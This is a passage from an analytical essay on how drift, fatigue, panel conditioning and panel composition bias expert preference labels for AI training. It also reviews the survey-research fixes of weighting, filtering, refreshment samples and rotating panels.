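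Both things may well have happened. The annotators had a written scheme with definitions, and most of the five interviewed said they had improved by returning to it repeatedly. Learning to tell two similar techniques apart is a real skill if the scheme draws the line in a sensible place. A developer who wants to report the labels as evidence of what psychologists think could show both sets of labels, without saying which is which, to psychologists who had never seen the scheme. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest adding tasks with objective answers, which would also help.

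The longer lists of intentions, reactions and consequences are better evidence of learning than the agreement figures. A language model compared each annotator's two lists with their order hidden, and experts checked its coding. It coded the second list of consequences as taking a broader view in 44% of cases and a narrower one in 23%. In the second list, annotators also more often described consequences as possible rather than certain, which seems like an improvement when the subject is what might happen to a teenager.

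The annotators' confidence is weaker evidence. It rose significantly in both a questionnaire and the certainty ratings, while agreement barely changed. The workload questionnaire is harder to interpret. Markiewicz and colleagues report that the annotators' scores for their own performance fell, and suggest that learning had made them more aware of their mistakes, but this is difficult to reconcile with their higher confidence. On the standard version of that questionnaire, a low performance score means success, so if the researchers used it unchanged, the annotators thought they had done better.

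Interviewees also said that they had moved from moderate ratings to confident, extreme ones. If physicians on a panel changed in the same way, a developer who gives strong preferences more weight would unintentionally give long-serving members more influence.

### Drift, fatigue and autopilot

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labeled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. After a training batch, they labeled seven batches of about 500 tweets. Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first of these to 0.60 in the last.

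The students also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, most clearly for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of autopilot, or labelling without much thought.

The run lengths alone don't establish that. If labels come in random order and $p_k$ is the share of label $k$, the average run is about

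$$\frac{1}{1 - \sum_k p_k^2}$$

In the finished dataset, 43% of tweets are neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, which would give an average run of 1.62 identical labels even if nobody labelled without paying attention. If a later batch had 60% neutral tweets, 30% negative and 10% positive, the average would be 1.85. Runs could have lengthened because the tweets changed, or because a student started calling more of them neutral. Each batch contained new tweets, so the study can't show whether anyone would have labelled an old one differently.

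Speed did not predict disagreement. The students sped up early, while agreement was still high, and agreement fell most after their pace had levelled off. The best predictor was the time between the first and last student's label on the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 on the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 on those where the gap was more than a day. The researchers think that people who work at the same time share a similar state of mind and level of energy, but the students may also have been sitting in the same room when they labelled so close together. The gaps were longest in the later batches, when end-of-term work was increasing, so the effect of the gap is hard to separate from the effect of fatigue.

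Hidden repeats test drift more directly. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied the phrase "rather than", which has become about seven times as common in language-technology papers since 2019. Two of the researchers judged 1,000 uses of it in two batches on different days, without knowing which papers they came from, and marked the ones that annoyed them. Each batch repeated 40 of its early items later on, in disguised form.

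One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats, and the other to 67. Few of the changes involved annoyance. The first annotator switched three items to "annoying" and four away from it, a net shift of about −1 percentage point. The second switched two items to "annoying" and none away from it, a shift of 2.5 percentage points. So the task doesn't seem to have made either of them much more irritable within a batch.

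The repeats couldn't detect changes in labeling between batches, however, and there were signs that it had changed. The second annotator found 5.6% of the uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, though chance could explain the rise. The first annotator marked none of 143 uses from 2019 as annoying in the first batch and 4 of 100 in the second, and reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. Both annotators also expected the 2026 papers to annoy them more.

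Eighty repeats per person is too few to detect a 3-point shift, which matters in AI training because tuning can enlarge it. If raters change a fifth of their labels on a second look, a developer needs roughly 850 repeats to estimate the net shift to within 3 points, and more if the changes cluster in a few people. That many repeats would be easy to collect across a large panel but not from a single rater.

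An average can also hide large differences in how individual raters change over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined 2,571 crowdworkers who had each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories in one session. Only 18 workers' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first half and the second. If everyone had been about 95% accurate throughout, chance would have produced one or two such cases. Half of the 18 had passed the checks for inattention.

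Mou and colleagues chose three of the 18 as models for simulated experts. One was nearly perfect for 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy halfway through and recovered completely. The third improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. A rule such as "discard everyone's last 50 labels" would work for the first but would discard good labels from the second.

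Mou and colleagues also simulated a radiologist who tires over the working week, using a study of 117,402 trainee reports. The trainees' reports matched the final versions less closely as each day went on, with some recovery after midday. But when they scaled this pattern to the accuracy of real radiologists, the drift was too small to change their system's decisions about when to consult the expert. They therefore amplified the drift for their experiments, so the gains they report don't show how much harm ordinary fatigue does.

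Tiredness that passes by the next morning can bias labels in much the same way as panel conditioning, but it is a separate effect. A physician who always labels in the evening after a hospital shift may be equally tired in her first month and her twelfth. Comparing her early and late labels would show no change, but the developer would still be learning the preferences of tired physicians.

### Raters under strain

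Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk ask whether something similar happens with distress. They define a *rater state shift* as a lasting, systematic change in a rater's condition during the work, and a *rater state confound* as a label that reflects this condition instead of a stable judgment of the answers. They suggest this could happen when someone labels violent material in the morning and compares chatbot answers in the afternoon, or when the comparisons themselves concern abuse and self-harm.

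They first predict that raters will increasingly prefer answers that validate the user unconditionally as they see more such material. The other four predictions concern the finished models. They expect models trained on such labels to validate more and redirect less when a user is in distress, and to offer support where other models would refuse to engage. These effects should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weak on neutral ones. Models trained by different groups of raters should also differ most on those emotional prompts.

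Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that developers and data firms keep private. Under the proposal, analysts would use those records to check whether preferences drift within a session or as a rater's recent share of disturbing prompts rises, after controlling for changes in subject, model and rubric. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would count stable preferences under those controls as evidence against their hypothesis. Physicians who review conversations about suicide would be an obvious group to study.

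Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned, but not yet run, a pilot without raters. It would give 200 prompts to three versions of one open model, saved at successive stages of training, and measure features such as how early an answer acknowledges the user's feelings. This would show whether their measurements are reliable and whether they detect differences between versions and types of prompt. Even a clear difference would not be evidence about tired or distressed people, as they acknowledge, because the preference ratings for the newly generated answers in this model's training came from GPT-4o, another AI system. A difference could also arise because a developer made a model warmer on purpose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have shown that a bias from raters' tiredness or distress could pass through training if it exists, but they have not tested whether it does.

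### Weeks with a chatbot

Studies that follow paid preference raters for weeks or months are hard to find. The closest published work is about ordinary users. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants considered a chatbot more competent and more useful with each successive session, whichever version they had. In experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time.

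Longer exposure may also change what raters' choices indicate. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people, some of whom used a chatbot designed to seek a relationship with them. Over four weeks, people's enjoyment of the chatbot diverged from their desire to keep using it, and their psychosocial health showed no discernible benefit. If raters changed in the same way, their choices would become a poorer guide to what they enjoy or what helps them.

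The participants in these studies were talking about their own lives, and a physician grading answers to strangers has much less reason to grow attached. But the studies make it less clear that new raters are the representative ones. If the target population is people who use a chatbot every day, repeated exposure has changed them too, and a rater seeing her first pair of answers represents only the newest users.

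In their study of annoying phrases, Zamaraeva and colleagues found that the raters behind open preference datasets favoured answers containing one such phrase. They suspect that raters comparing two answers reward the phrase for sounding careful and can't tell how tiresome it becomes over a longer text. A physician who has read 2,700 chatbot answers may be sick of such phrases. Her labels would then seem to have drifted compared with a newcomer's, although they might better predict what a daily user will think after a few months.

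## Weighting and filtering labels already collected

A developer that suspects its panel is lopsided may not want to pay for new labels. If it recorded who gave each existing label, it can instead apply two cheap methods from survey research. Survey researchers, whose samples are almost always lopsided, usually give more weight to people from underrepresented groups and sometimes discard answers that look unreliable.

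### Post-stratification and raking

Suppose 40 physicians judge the clonidine pair. Thirty work in hospitals and ten in the community, while the profession as a whole is half and half. A post-stratification weight is a group's share of the target population divided by its share of the panel:

$$w_{\text{hospital}} = \frac{0.50}{0.75} \approx 0.67 \qquad w_{\text{community}} = \frac{0.50}{0.25} = 2$$

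If 24 of the hospital doctors and 4 of the community doctors prefer answer A, the raw preference for A is 70%. The weighted preference is $(0.67 \times 24 + 2 \times 4)/40$, or 60%. With the training settings used earlier ($\beta = 0.5$ and equal starting odds), a model trained on the raw labels would give A 84% of the time, and a model trained on the weighted labels would give it 69% of the time.

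Weighting makes the result less precise, because ten people now determine half of it. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives the number of equally weighted raters that would be as precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{40^2}{30 \times 0.67^2 + 10 \times 2^2} = 30$$

Weighting increases the 95% margin of error from about 15 points to 18. For a panel of this size, it reduces the total error (squared bias plus variance) only if it removes more than about 4.6 points of bias. For 400 raters in the same proportions, the threshold is 1.4 points. These figures assume one judgment per physician. When each physician supplies hundreds, the design effect applies as well.

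Weighting on several characteristics takes more information. *AAPOR Report on Online Panels* (Baker, Blumberg and colleagues, 2010), a review for the American pollsters' association, gives the example of three age groups, two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. Post-stratification on all three characteristics needs a population figure for each of the 24 combinations, while raking needs only the nine separate totals. In raking, the analyst adjusts the weights to match the totals for each characteristic in turn. Each adjustment disturbs the earlier matches, so the analyst repeats the cycle until all the totals match.

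Suppose half the profession is also over 45, compared with only ten of the 40 panel members.

| Group | Members | Weight for workplace only | Weight after raking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, 45 or younger | 24 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Hospital, over 45 | 6 | 0.67 | 1.27 |
| Community, 45 or younger | 6 | 2 | 1.27 |
| Community, over 45 | 4 | 2 | 3.10 |

The raked weights match both totals, but an older community doctor counts six times as much as a younger hospital doctor, and the effective number of raters falls to 25. Raking also preserves the panel's association between age and workplace. If that association is different in the profession as a whole, the weighted shares of the four combinations will be wrong even though both totals are right.

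Baker and colleagues point out that post-stratification assumes people who share the weighting characteristics will give similar answers. Here, the ten community doctors on the panel would have to judge like the community doctors who never joined. If they don't, weighting can make the estimate worse. Suppose half of hospital doctors prefer A, both on and off the panel, while 40% of all community doctors prefer it but 70% of those on the panel do. The true figure is 45%, the raw panel estimate is 55%, and the weighted estimate is 60%, because weighting doubles the influence of the ten unrepresentative community doctors.

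### Empty groups and experienced raters

If the panel had no community doctors, the formula would divide by zero, and there would be no labels from them to weight. The developer could merge the two groups, but that would mean assuming that community doctors agree with hospital doctors.

A nearly empty group is almost as bad. If a panel has 39 hospital doctors and one community doctor, the community doctor gets a weight of 20, and the panel is about as precise as four equally weighted raters. Analysts often cap extreme weights, which reduces the estimate's variance but brings back some of the bias.

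Weights don't undo panel conditioning either, because they change how much a label counts, not the label itself. If the work has made every member 10 percentage points more likely to choose A, the raw and weighted shares choosing A are both 10 points too high. If it has shifted only the community doctors, by 20 points, the raw share moves by 5 points and the weighted share by 10.

Weighting panel members by their labelling experience would not work, because nearly everyone in the profession has none and every panel member has some after the first few days. People without experience are therefore another group with no panel members to weight. If the developer kept each member's earliest labels, it could give those more weight, but members made them while still learning the task.

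Even that may not be possible with the available records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps, identify the rater less reliably, and usually omit what the rater had seen beforehand.

### Copying labels with PAIR

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapts post-stratification to training data. Its method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), copies labels from underrepresented groups so that an ordinary training program can use the result.

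In their example, the population consists of equal numbers of two types of people, but each item has six labels from type A and three from type B. (These letters have nothing to do with the two clonidine answers.) The algorithm has three steps:

1. Calculate the post-stratification weights. Type A gets $0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75$ and type B gets $0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5$.
2. Multiply all the weights by a convenient constant. Multiplying by 4/3 turns them into 1 and 2.
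3. Round each weight to a whole number and include the label that many times. Type A's labels appear once and type B's twice, so each item ends up with six of each.

PAIR would include each community doctor's label three times, turning the 40 physicians' labels into 60. These would be only as precise as 30 independent labels, since a copy adds no information. Rounding can also distort the balance. With 25 hospital and 15 community doctors, for instance, the weights are 0.8 and 1.33. Scaling them to 1 and 1.67 and rounding to 1 and 2 gives the hospital doctors 25 labels and the community doctors 30. A larger scaling constant solves this by using three copies of each hospital label and five of each community label, for 75 labels per group.

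Eckman and colleagues tested the method by simulating two types of annotator for 3,000 tweets that many people had already labelled for offensive language and hate speech. Type A annotators were 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive, and type B annotators were that much more likely. They trained RoBERTa, a text classifier, on a balanced dataset, two datasets dominated by type A, and one corrected with PAIR.

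They scored the classifiers on calibration error and F1 score. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability that a tweet is offensive and the share of annotators who called it offensive. The F1 score uses only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions, and combines the share of flagged tweets that were offensive with the share of offensive tweets that were flagged.

For offensive language, the unbalanced datasets led to worse calibration, and the error grew as the two types differed more. The corrected dataset did about as well as the balanced one. F1 scores were similar for all four datasets, which makes sense because a classifier that outputs 60% when it should output 75% still assigns the same label.

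That difference matters a great deal in a reward model. With the earlier training settings, if the reward model predicts 60%, the tuned model gives the favoured answer 69% of the time, and if it predicts 75%, the tuned model gives that answer 90% of the time. Both predictions rank the same answer first, so a developer who checks only how often the reward model favours the answer raters preferred, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, could miss the imbalance.

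PAIR brought no clear gain for hate speech, which made up only 16.7% of the original labels. Over part of the range, the unbalanced datasets led to better calibration than the balanced one. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech combined with the design of their simulation. If 5% of the original annotators saw hate speech in a tweet, a shift of 20 points raises type B's rate to 25%, but type A's rate can't fall below zero. The simulated population's average is then 12.5%, so a balanced dataset has a higher rate than the original 5% used to score the classifier.

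They repeated the analysis on ambiguous tweets, which between 40% and 60% of the original annotators had flagged. Here the corrected and balanced datasets gave similar results for hate speech, and both appeared to do better than the unbalanced ones on calibration and F1. This is encouraging for preference data, where the close calls are the ones that a panel's composition affects. But the result comes from only 360 tweets for hate speech and 267 for offensive language.

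The simulation also tested PAIR under ideal conditions. Simulated annotators differed from the average only because of their type, and the researchers knew everyone's type. Real annotators of the same type vary, and those who volunteer may differ from those who don't. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that weighting reduces bias only when the characteristics used to set the weights are related to the labels.

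Preference data raise two further difficulties that the tweets did not. Each tweet had at least nine labels, but many preference pairs have only one, so copying a community doctor's labels also copies the questions she happened to judge. If she mostly judged questions about children's fevers, the reward model will be trained on more of those. Where three physicians judged each pair, a developer who has kept only the majority's verdict cannot weight the labels by rater. Eckman and colleagues also trained only a classifier, so they did not test what happens when a second model is tuned to maximise its scores.

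### Weighting real preference data

The nearest published test is in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026). The researchers used PRISM, a public dataset in which ordinary people from many countries scored chatbot answers and gave details about themselves. They tried to make 1,394 raters resemble American adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age.

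Sana and colleagues used an algorithm designed for citizens' assemblies to construct a lottery among panels of 145 raters, each panel meeting quotas on all seven characteristics. They trained one model on the choices of one panel drawn from this lottery, and another on the choices of all the raters, weighting each rater by their chance of selection. They trained both with direct preference optimization, which adjusts a language model to fit people's choices without a separate reward model.

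GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. Compared with the model trained on the unweighted data, the weighted model ranked higher 52.0% of the time, and the model trained on the selected panel ranked higher 61.8% of the time.

Sana and colleagues conclude that choosing a representative panel works better than correcting the data afterwards. I doubt the experiment shows this. They prove that the objective for training on one panel, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, equals the objective for training with the weights. So if representativeness were producing the gain, the two methods should perform about equally well on average.

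One possible explanation is repetition. All the models received the same number of training updates, but the panel supplied only 5,737 comparisons, against 57,750 in the full dataset. The panel's model was trained on each comparison about 20 times, and the models using the full dataset about twice. A model trained on a ready-made American subset of 230 raters repeated each comparison about 12 times, and it finished second. Sana and colleagues retrained the two small-data models for fewer steps, to match how far the other models had moved from their starting point, and the ranking did not change. But the panel's model still repeated each comparison about 12 times. Training a model on comparisons from 145 raters drawn without quotas would show how much the quotas contributed.

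The 52.0% result is clearer, with a confidence interval of 50.6% to 53.4%, but it reflects two changes. Sana and colleagues weighted raters by demographics, and they also gave prolific raters no more total influence than occasional raters with the same demographic weight. The second change may explain some of the small gain.

Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States. The rest lived in Britain or elsewhere but matched Americans on recorded traits. A developer with physicians in 60 countries could make the same substitution by using a Danish cardiologist in place of an American one of the same age and sex, even though their health systems differ.

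Tests that weight a reward model's data by rater group are harder to find. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights reward models' training examples, using human preference data, but it does so to produce a specialised model from mixed sources using a target dataset. For an expert panel, the target dataset could be judgments from a random sample of the profession. A developer could use a few hundred of these judgments to look for the weights that make the panel's labels predict them best, instead of guessing which characteristics matter.

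### Weighting the test instead of the training

*Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of weighting a model's training data and weighting its test data. The data came from a US government health survey that deliberately oversamples older people. In the raw data, 14.9% of participants had diabetes, but the weighted estimate for the population was 12.1%.

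The researchers measured performance as the chance that a model gives a random person with diabetes a higher score than a random person without it. A simple model based on age and body mass index scored 0.743 on the raw data, and the same model scored 0.775 when they weighted the test to match the population.

Weighting the training data had a less reliable effect. With a more flexible model and a weighted test, it raised the score from 0.809 to 0.830, but the confidence intervals overlapped. In cross-validation, which tests a model on people left out of its training, weighted training did slightly worse (0.763 against 0.768 with people divided at random). Oh and colleagues recommend weighting the test data if only one of the two can be weighted.

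A developer can follow this advice without retraining anything. Suppose a reward model agrees with hospital doctors 76% of the time and with community doctors 60% of the time. On a panel of 30 hospital doctors and 10 community doctors, its overall score is 72%. If the profession is split evenly between the two groups, weighting the panel to match lowers the score to 68%. Reporting the groups separately shows that the model agrees less often with community doctors, which either average would hide.

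The finding that weighted training matters little may not carry over to reward models. The diabetes models had age as an input, so they could learn that older people have a higher risk regardless of how many the survey included. A reward model's input normally includes the question and the answer but not who judged them. When hospital and community doctors disagree, its score falls somewhere between their judgments, depending on how many labels each group supplied. Weighting could therefore affect a reward model much more than the diabetes models. The health survey also began as a random sample with known chances of selection, which a panel of volunteers lacks.

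### Richer models and the information they need

Multilevel regression with post-stratification deals better with small groups. Oh and colleagues mention a study that used it to estimate rates of chronic lung disease in small areas from a national telephone survey. The analyst first fits a model that predicts people's answers from their characteristics, and then averages the predictions according to each group's share of the population. A group with few members borrows information from similar groups. In simplified form,

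$$\text{estimate} = \frac{n}{n+k} \times \text{group's own average} + \frac{k}{n+k} \times \text{prediction from similar groups}$$

where $n$ is the number of people in the group. The constant $k$ is the variance among people within a group divided by the variance of the groups' true averages around their predictions.

Suppose one of the panel's four older community doctors prefers answer A, but the model predicts from the other doctors' choices that 50% of this group would. If groups typically differ from their predictions by 20 percentage points, $k$ is about 6, and the estimate is 40%. With 40 such doctors and the same 25% preference, the estimate would be 28%. With no such doctors, the estimate would be the 50% prediction, which relies on the assumption that the group resembles its neighbours.

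A developer could build something similar by giving the reward model the rater's characteristics, predicting each group's choices, and weighting the predictions by each group's share of the profession. The result depends on whether the developer averages percentages or reward gaps. If 99% of one group and 30% of an equally large one prefer A, the average of the two percentages is 64.5%. Averaging the two groups' reward gaps and applying the Bradley–Terry formula gives 87%, because near-unanimity produces a very large gap.

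All of this depends on having the right characteristics, together with figures for the profession.

| Characteristic | Reason to expect an effect | Source of figures for the profession |
|---|---|---|
| Specialty | Cardiologists who performed invasive procedures favoured angiography more than other physicians did | Licensing or certification records |
| Employer | So did physicians at hospitals that offered bypass surgery | Workforce surveys |
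| Country | The cost of a same-day visit varies | National registers |
| Interest in AI | Physicians who answer surveys are often more interested in the topic | None; needs a new survey |
| Attitude to risk | It decides many choices between two accurate answers | None; needs a new survey |

Weighting on the characteristics that are easiest to obtain is unlikely to be enough. Baker and colleagues cite research in which standard demographics alone probably failed to correct for the absence of people without home internet, although a longer list of variables could. That research did not cover the other ways in which people who join volunteer panels differ from people who don't.

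Propensity weighting can adjust for differences in attitude between a panel and its profession. It requires a reference survey, ideally of a random sample of the profession, that includes some of the same questions the panel answered. The analyst combines the two groups and models how likely someone with given answers is to come from the panel rather than the reference survey. Panel members whose answers are more common in the panel than in the reference survey then get less weight. For example, a developer could ask both groups how much they like using AI and, if enthusiasts are overrepresented on the panel, give their labels less weight.

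Baker and colleagues warn that this also reduces precision, and that a poor model can increase the variance without reducing the bias. The weights also cannot correct for physicians who avoid both the panel and the reference survey.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Every method so far assumes that a label records a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check this before deciding how to combine labels. In PRISM, the dataset that Sana and colleagues weighted, one rater scored the same polite reply to the same greeting three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Giving that rater more weight would only increase the influence of arbitrary scores.

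Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same rater gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning the rater had no preference to report. They attributed 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, as when a rater judged a neutral answer first by whether it was balanced and later by whether it was evasive. Four looked like mistakes in the task, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. They recommend excluding or down-weighting non-attitudes, but improving the question when raters construct their preferences as they answer.

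Their evidence on filtering comes from another dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average. Removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests. In the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half judged, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% may include both sets of changes, in which case removing the inconsistent raters flipped only about 11% of the verdicts. Removing half the raters at random would also flip some close verdicts, so not every change reflects the raters' inconsistency.

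The measure of inconsistency in this analysis was not a repeat of the same item. For each rater and topic, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of her scores within the topic}}{\text{variance expected from a random selection of her scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the topic doesn't help predict how an expert will score a request. This has been interpreted as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but it could also describe an expert who pays close attention to details. Suppose one physician sends every dizzy patient to a doctor the same day. Another sends half of them, depending on their medication and whether they have fallen, and also sends half of her patients with other complaints. The first has a ratio of 0 and the second a ratio of about 1, so this filter would keep the physician who treats every dizzy patient the same way.

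It is therefore unclear whether the filter removed noise or people with a different outlook. Noise alone could explain the 13-point gap. If careful raters average 75 and random answers average 50, raters who answer half the questions at random will average 62.5 and look more permissive. But the inconsistent raters may really be more permissive, perhaps because they object to particular requests rather than whole topics.

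A consistency check that passed A's supporters more often than B's would bias the panel in the same way as the trial task described earlier, even if the mix of hospital and community doctors stayed the same. Demographic weights wouldn't restore the lost views. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

Repeating identical items is a fairer test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest hiding 15 to 20 repeats in each rater's work, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. These repeats can identify people who click at random, but they are too few to judge borderline cases. With 20 repeats and a cut-off of 70% agreement, about 9% of raters whose true consistency is 80% would fail by chance, which could mean dismissing three or four good physicians from a panel of 40. A quarter of raters whose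 true consistency is 60% would pass.

Before removing people who fail, a developer could compare their labels with everyone else's. Random clickers should choose A about half the time, even when one answer is plainly dangerous. People who reject the dangerous answers but waver between two acceptable ones show that they find the choice close, which is useful information. Giving their wavering labels less weight would discard less of that information than removing the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether either approach improves a reward model.

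A consistency check also can't detect a rater who reliably applies an unusual standard. The psychiatrist who gave 332 of 360 answers the same mark for boundaries would probably pass easily. A panel member who has learned over months of work to choose whichever answer includes an emergency warning probably would too. If practice makes raters more consistent by teaching them such rules, filtering for consistency will favour the members whom panel work has changed most.

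## Recruiting and rotating panel members differently

Weighting and filtering can only change how much each label counts, and all the labels come from people who joined the panel and stayed. A developer has to recruit or schedule people differently to find out how other physicians would judge the clonidine pair, or how the members would judge it if they were new.

### Registers and refusers

Advertisements for labelling work mostly reach people who are looking for it. A developer that draws names at random from a licensing register also reaches physicians who would never have seen an advertisement, and it knows whom it invited. Random sampling removes the selection bias caused by who hears about the work, but not the bias caused by who accepts.

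Tutty, West and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Distress and Occupational Burnout in US Physicians*, emailed a survey to 90,000 people on a nearly complete list of American physicians. Of those the email reached, 7.5% replied. In separate samples, the response rate was 12.2% with a $20 gift card and 12.1% with a paper questionnaire. Respondents closely matched the profession demographically. For example, 39.6% were women, compared with 37.9% of practising physicians.

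At a 12.2% response rate, a developer would need to invite about 1,030 physicians to recruit 126. Answering a questionnaire is also much less work than months of evening labelling, so a register is probably better for recruiting people for a few hours than for filling a standing panel. Some of those people will be bad at the task, and any test that removes them can reintroduce selection effects.

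Following up refusers addresses the remaining nonresponse. In the earlier example, the developer invited 2,000 physicians and signed up 300, of whom 60% preferred answer A. Suppose it now picks 100 of the other 1,700 at random and pays them well to judge this one pair, without joining anything. If 60 of them answer and half prefer A, the estimate for everyone invited is

$$0.15 \times 60\% + 0.85 \times 50\% = 51.5\%$$

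Because only 60 people answered the follow-up, the margin of error is about 11 points. The calculation also assumes that the 40 who ignored the second request, who represent 34% of everyone invited, would have split like those who answered.

Evidence is mixed on whether refusers differ from respondents. Tutty and colleagues offered a random sample of 1,000 nonresponders $20 for a shorter survey, and those who answered did not differ significantly from the original respondents on burnout or work-life balance. In the Dutch opioid survey, however, refusers had less experience of the subject. Following up with nonresponders needn't be expensive. Brtnikova and colleagues raised the response rate by about 11 percentage points by mailing one more questionnaire in a hand-addressed envelope of a different size and colour.

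### What a fresh comparison group can separate

A refreshment sample is a group of new people who answer the same questions at the same time as established members. Any change in the whole profession, such as a new guideline, affects both groups, so the gap between them comes from conditioning, attrition or chance. In *Can I use a Panel?*, Das, Toepoel and van Soest divide that gap in two. Let $S$ be the share of remaining members who now give a certain answer, $F$ the share of fresh recruits who give it, and $S^*$ the share of remaining members who would have given it if nobody had asked them before:

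$$S - F = \underbrace{(S - S^*)}_{\text{conditioning}} + \underbrace{(S^* - F)}_{\text{attrition}}$$

Nobody can observe $S^*$. But if a share $r$ of the original members remain, it must lie within these limits:

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{F-(1-r)}{r}\right) \le S^* \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{F}{r}\right)$$

The upper limit assumes that as many as possible of the people who would have given the answer stayed, and the lower limit assumes that as many as possible of them left.

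The three researchers tried this on a Dutch internet panel. In 2003, 19.3% of members said they knew what campylobacter was (a bacterium that causes food poisoning). Two years later, 28.1% of the remaining members said so, compared with 21.9% of a refreshment sample. About 19% of the original members had dropped out, so the conditioning effect could be anywhere from 1 to 24 percentage points, and the lower figure was not significantly different from zero. For a question about whether people had heard of a pensions foundation, only 11% had dropped out, and the conditioning effect was at least 3.9 points, which was significant without any assumption about who had left.

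To get a single figure, the researchers had to make an assumption about dropouts. If leaving was unrelated to people's second answers, the whole 6.2-point gap on campylobacter was conditioning. If leaving depended only on their first answers, conditioning was 6.0 points. If remaining members differed from the full group by as much at the second survey as at the first, it was 5.9 points. These estimates are close because members who stayed and those who left had given similar first answers.

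They found conditioning on three of four knowledge questions and none on attitudes, behaviour or expectations. The result for attitudes is only weakly reassuring. Their estimate for attitudes to Turkey joining the European Union was 1.8 points with a standard error of about 2.2, so the data are compatible with an effect of 6 points. Members had also answered the question only once before.

On the clonidine panel, 100 of 200 physicians remained after a year, and 80% of those 100 preferred A. Suppose 75% of a fresh group recruited in the same way prefer it. With half the members gone, $S^*$ could be anywhere between 50% and 100%, so conditioning could have moved the remaining members anywhere from 30 points towards A to 20 points away from it. If only a tenth had left, the range would be from 8 points towards A to 3 points away. Keeping attrition low therefore narrows the range even when the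 developer doesn't know why people leave.

First answers can narrow the range, but they can also mislead. If 75% of the remaining physicians preferred A in their first month, the whole 5-point rise is due to conditioning under the third assumption. But the records were the same in an earlier example where the panel had no influence, because physicians who had switched to B for other reasons then quit. In *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples*, Okubo (2026) simulated a similar process, in which people's temporary state affected whether they left. The correction based on first answers overstated a conditioning effect of less than 0.2 by about 0.1.

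Researchers can instead compare established members only with those newcomers who go on to stay as long, as was done with the General Social Survey. They must wait to see which newcomers stay, and in Okubo's simulations the method failed when the reasons for leaving had changed over time. When he applied five methods to a Japanese panel, each found differences between old and new members on between 9 and 29 of the same 268 items. Only three items differed under all five methods.

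All five methods did show that established members chose extreme categories less often (by 0.22 to 0.31 standard deviations) and middle ones more often. If preference raters did the same, they would choose "strongly prefer" less often the longer they stayed on a panel, the opposite of what annotators in the social-influence study reported about themselves. But the Japanese newcomers returned their questionnaires by mail, while interviewers collected the established members' forms in person. None of the five methods can remove the effect of that difference.

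How a developer recruits its fresh group determines what the comparison measures. Newcomers recruited through the same advertisements and screening as the panel share its original selection bias, so differences between the two groups reflect what has happened since the panel members joined. Comparing the panel with a sample from a register measures its total difference from the profession, provided that refusals don't distort the sample. Hillygus and Snell (2015), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, add that recruits from online panels may already be conditioned by other surveys. Likewise, a physician who is new to one data firm might have spent the past year grading answers for another.

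OpenAI seems to have come closest to trying this when it hired a second group of raters to judge InstructGPT, but it did not report how the new raters' labels compared with the original raters' early and late labels on the same pairs.

### Rotation in unemployment surveys

A rotating panel adds new members and retires old ones on a schedule, so some of its members are always new. *A dynamic factor model approach to incorporate Big Data* (2019) describes the Dutch labour-force survey, which adds a new sample every month, interviews each sample five times at three-month intervals, and then drops it.

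The American survey behind the official unemployment rate interviews people at about 60,000 addresses a month. Each address is in the survey for four months, out for eight, and in for four more. Every month therefore includes eight groups at different stages, and the unemployment rate should be the same in each, apart from chance. In the first half of 2014, the rate was 7.5% in the group on its first interview and 6.1% in the group on its last. The official figure was 6.5%.

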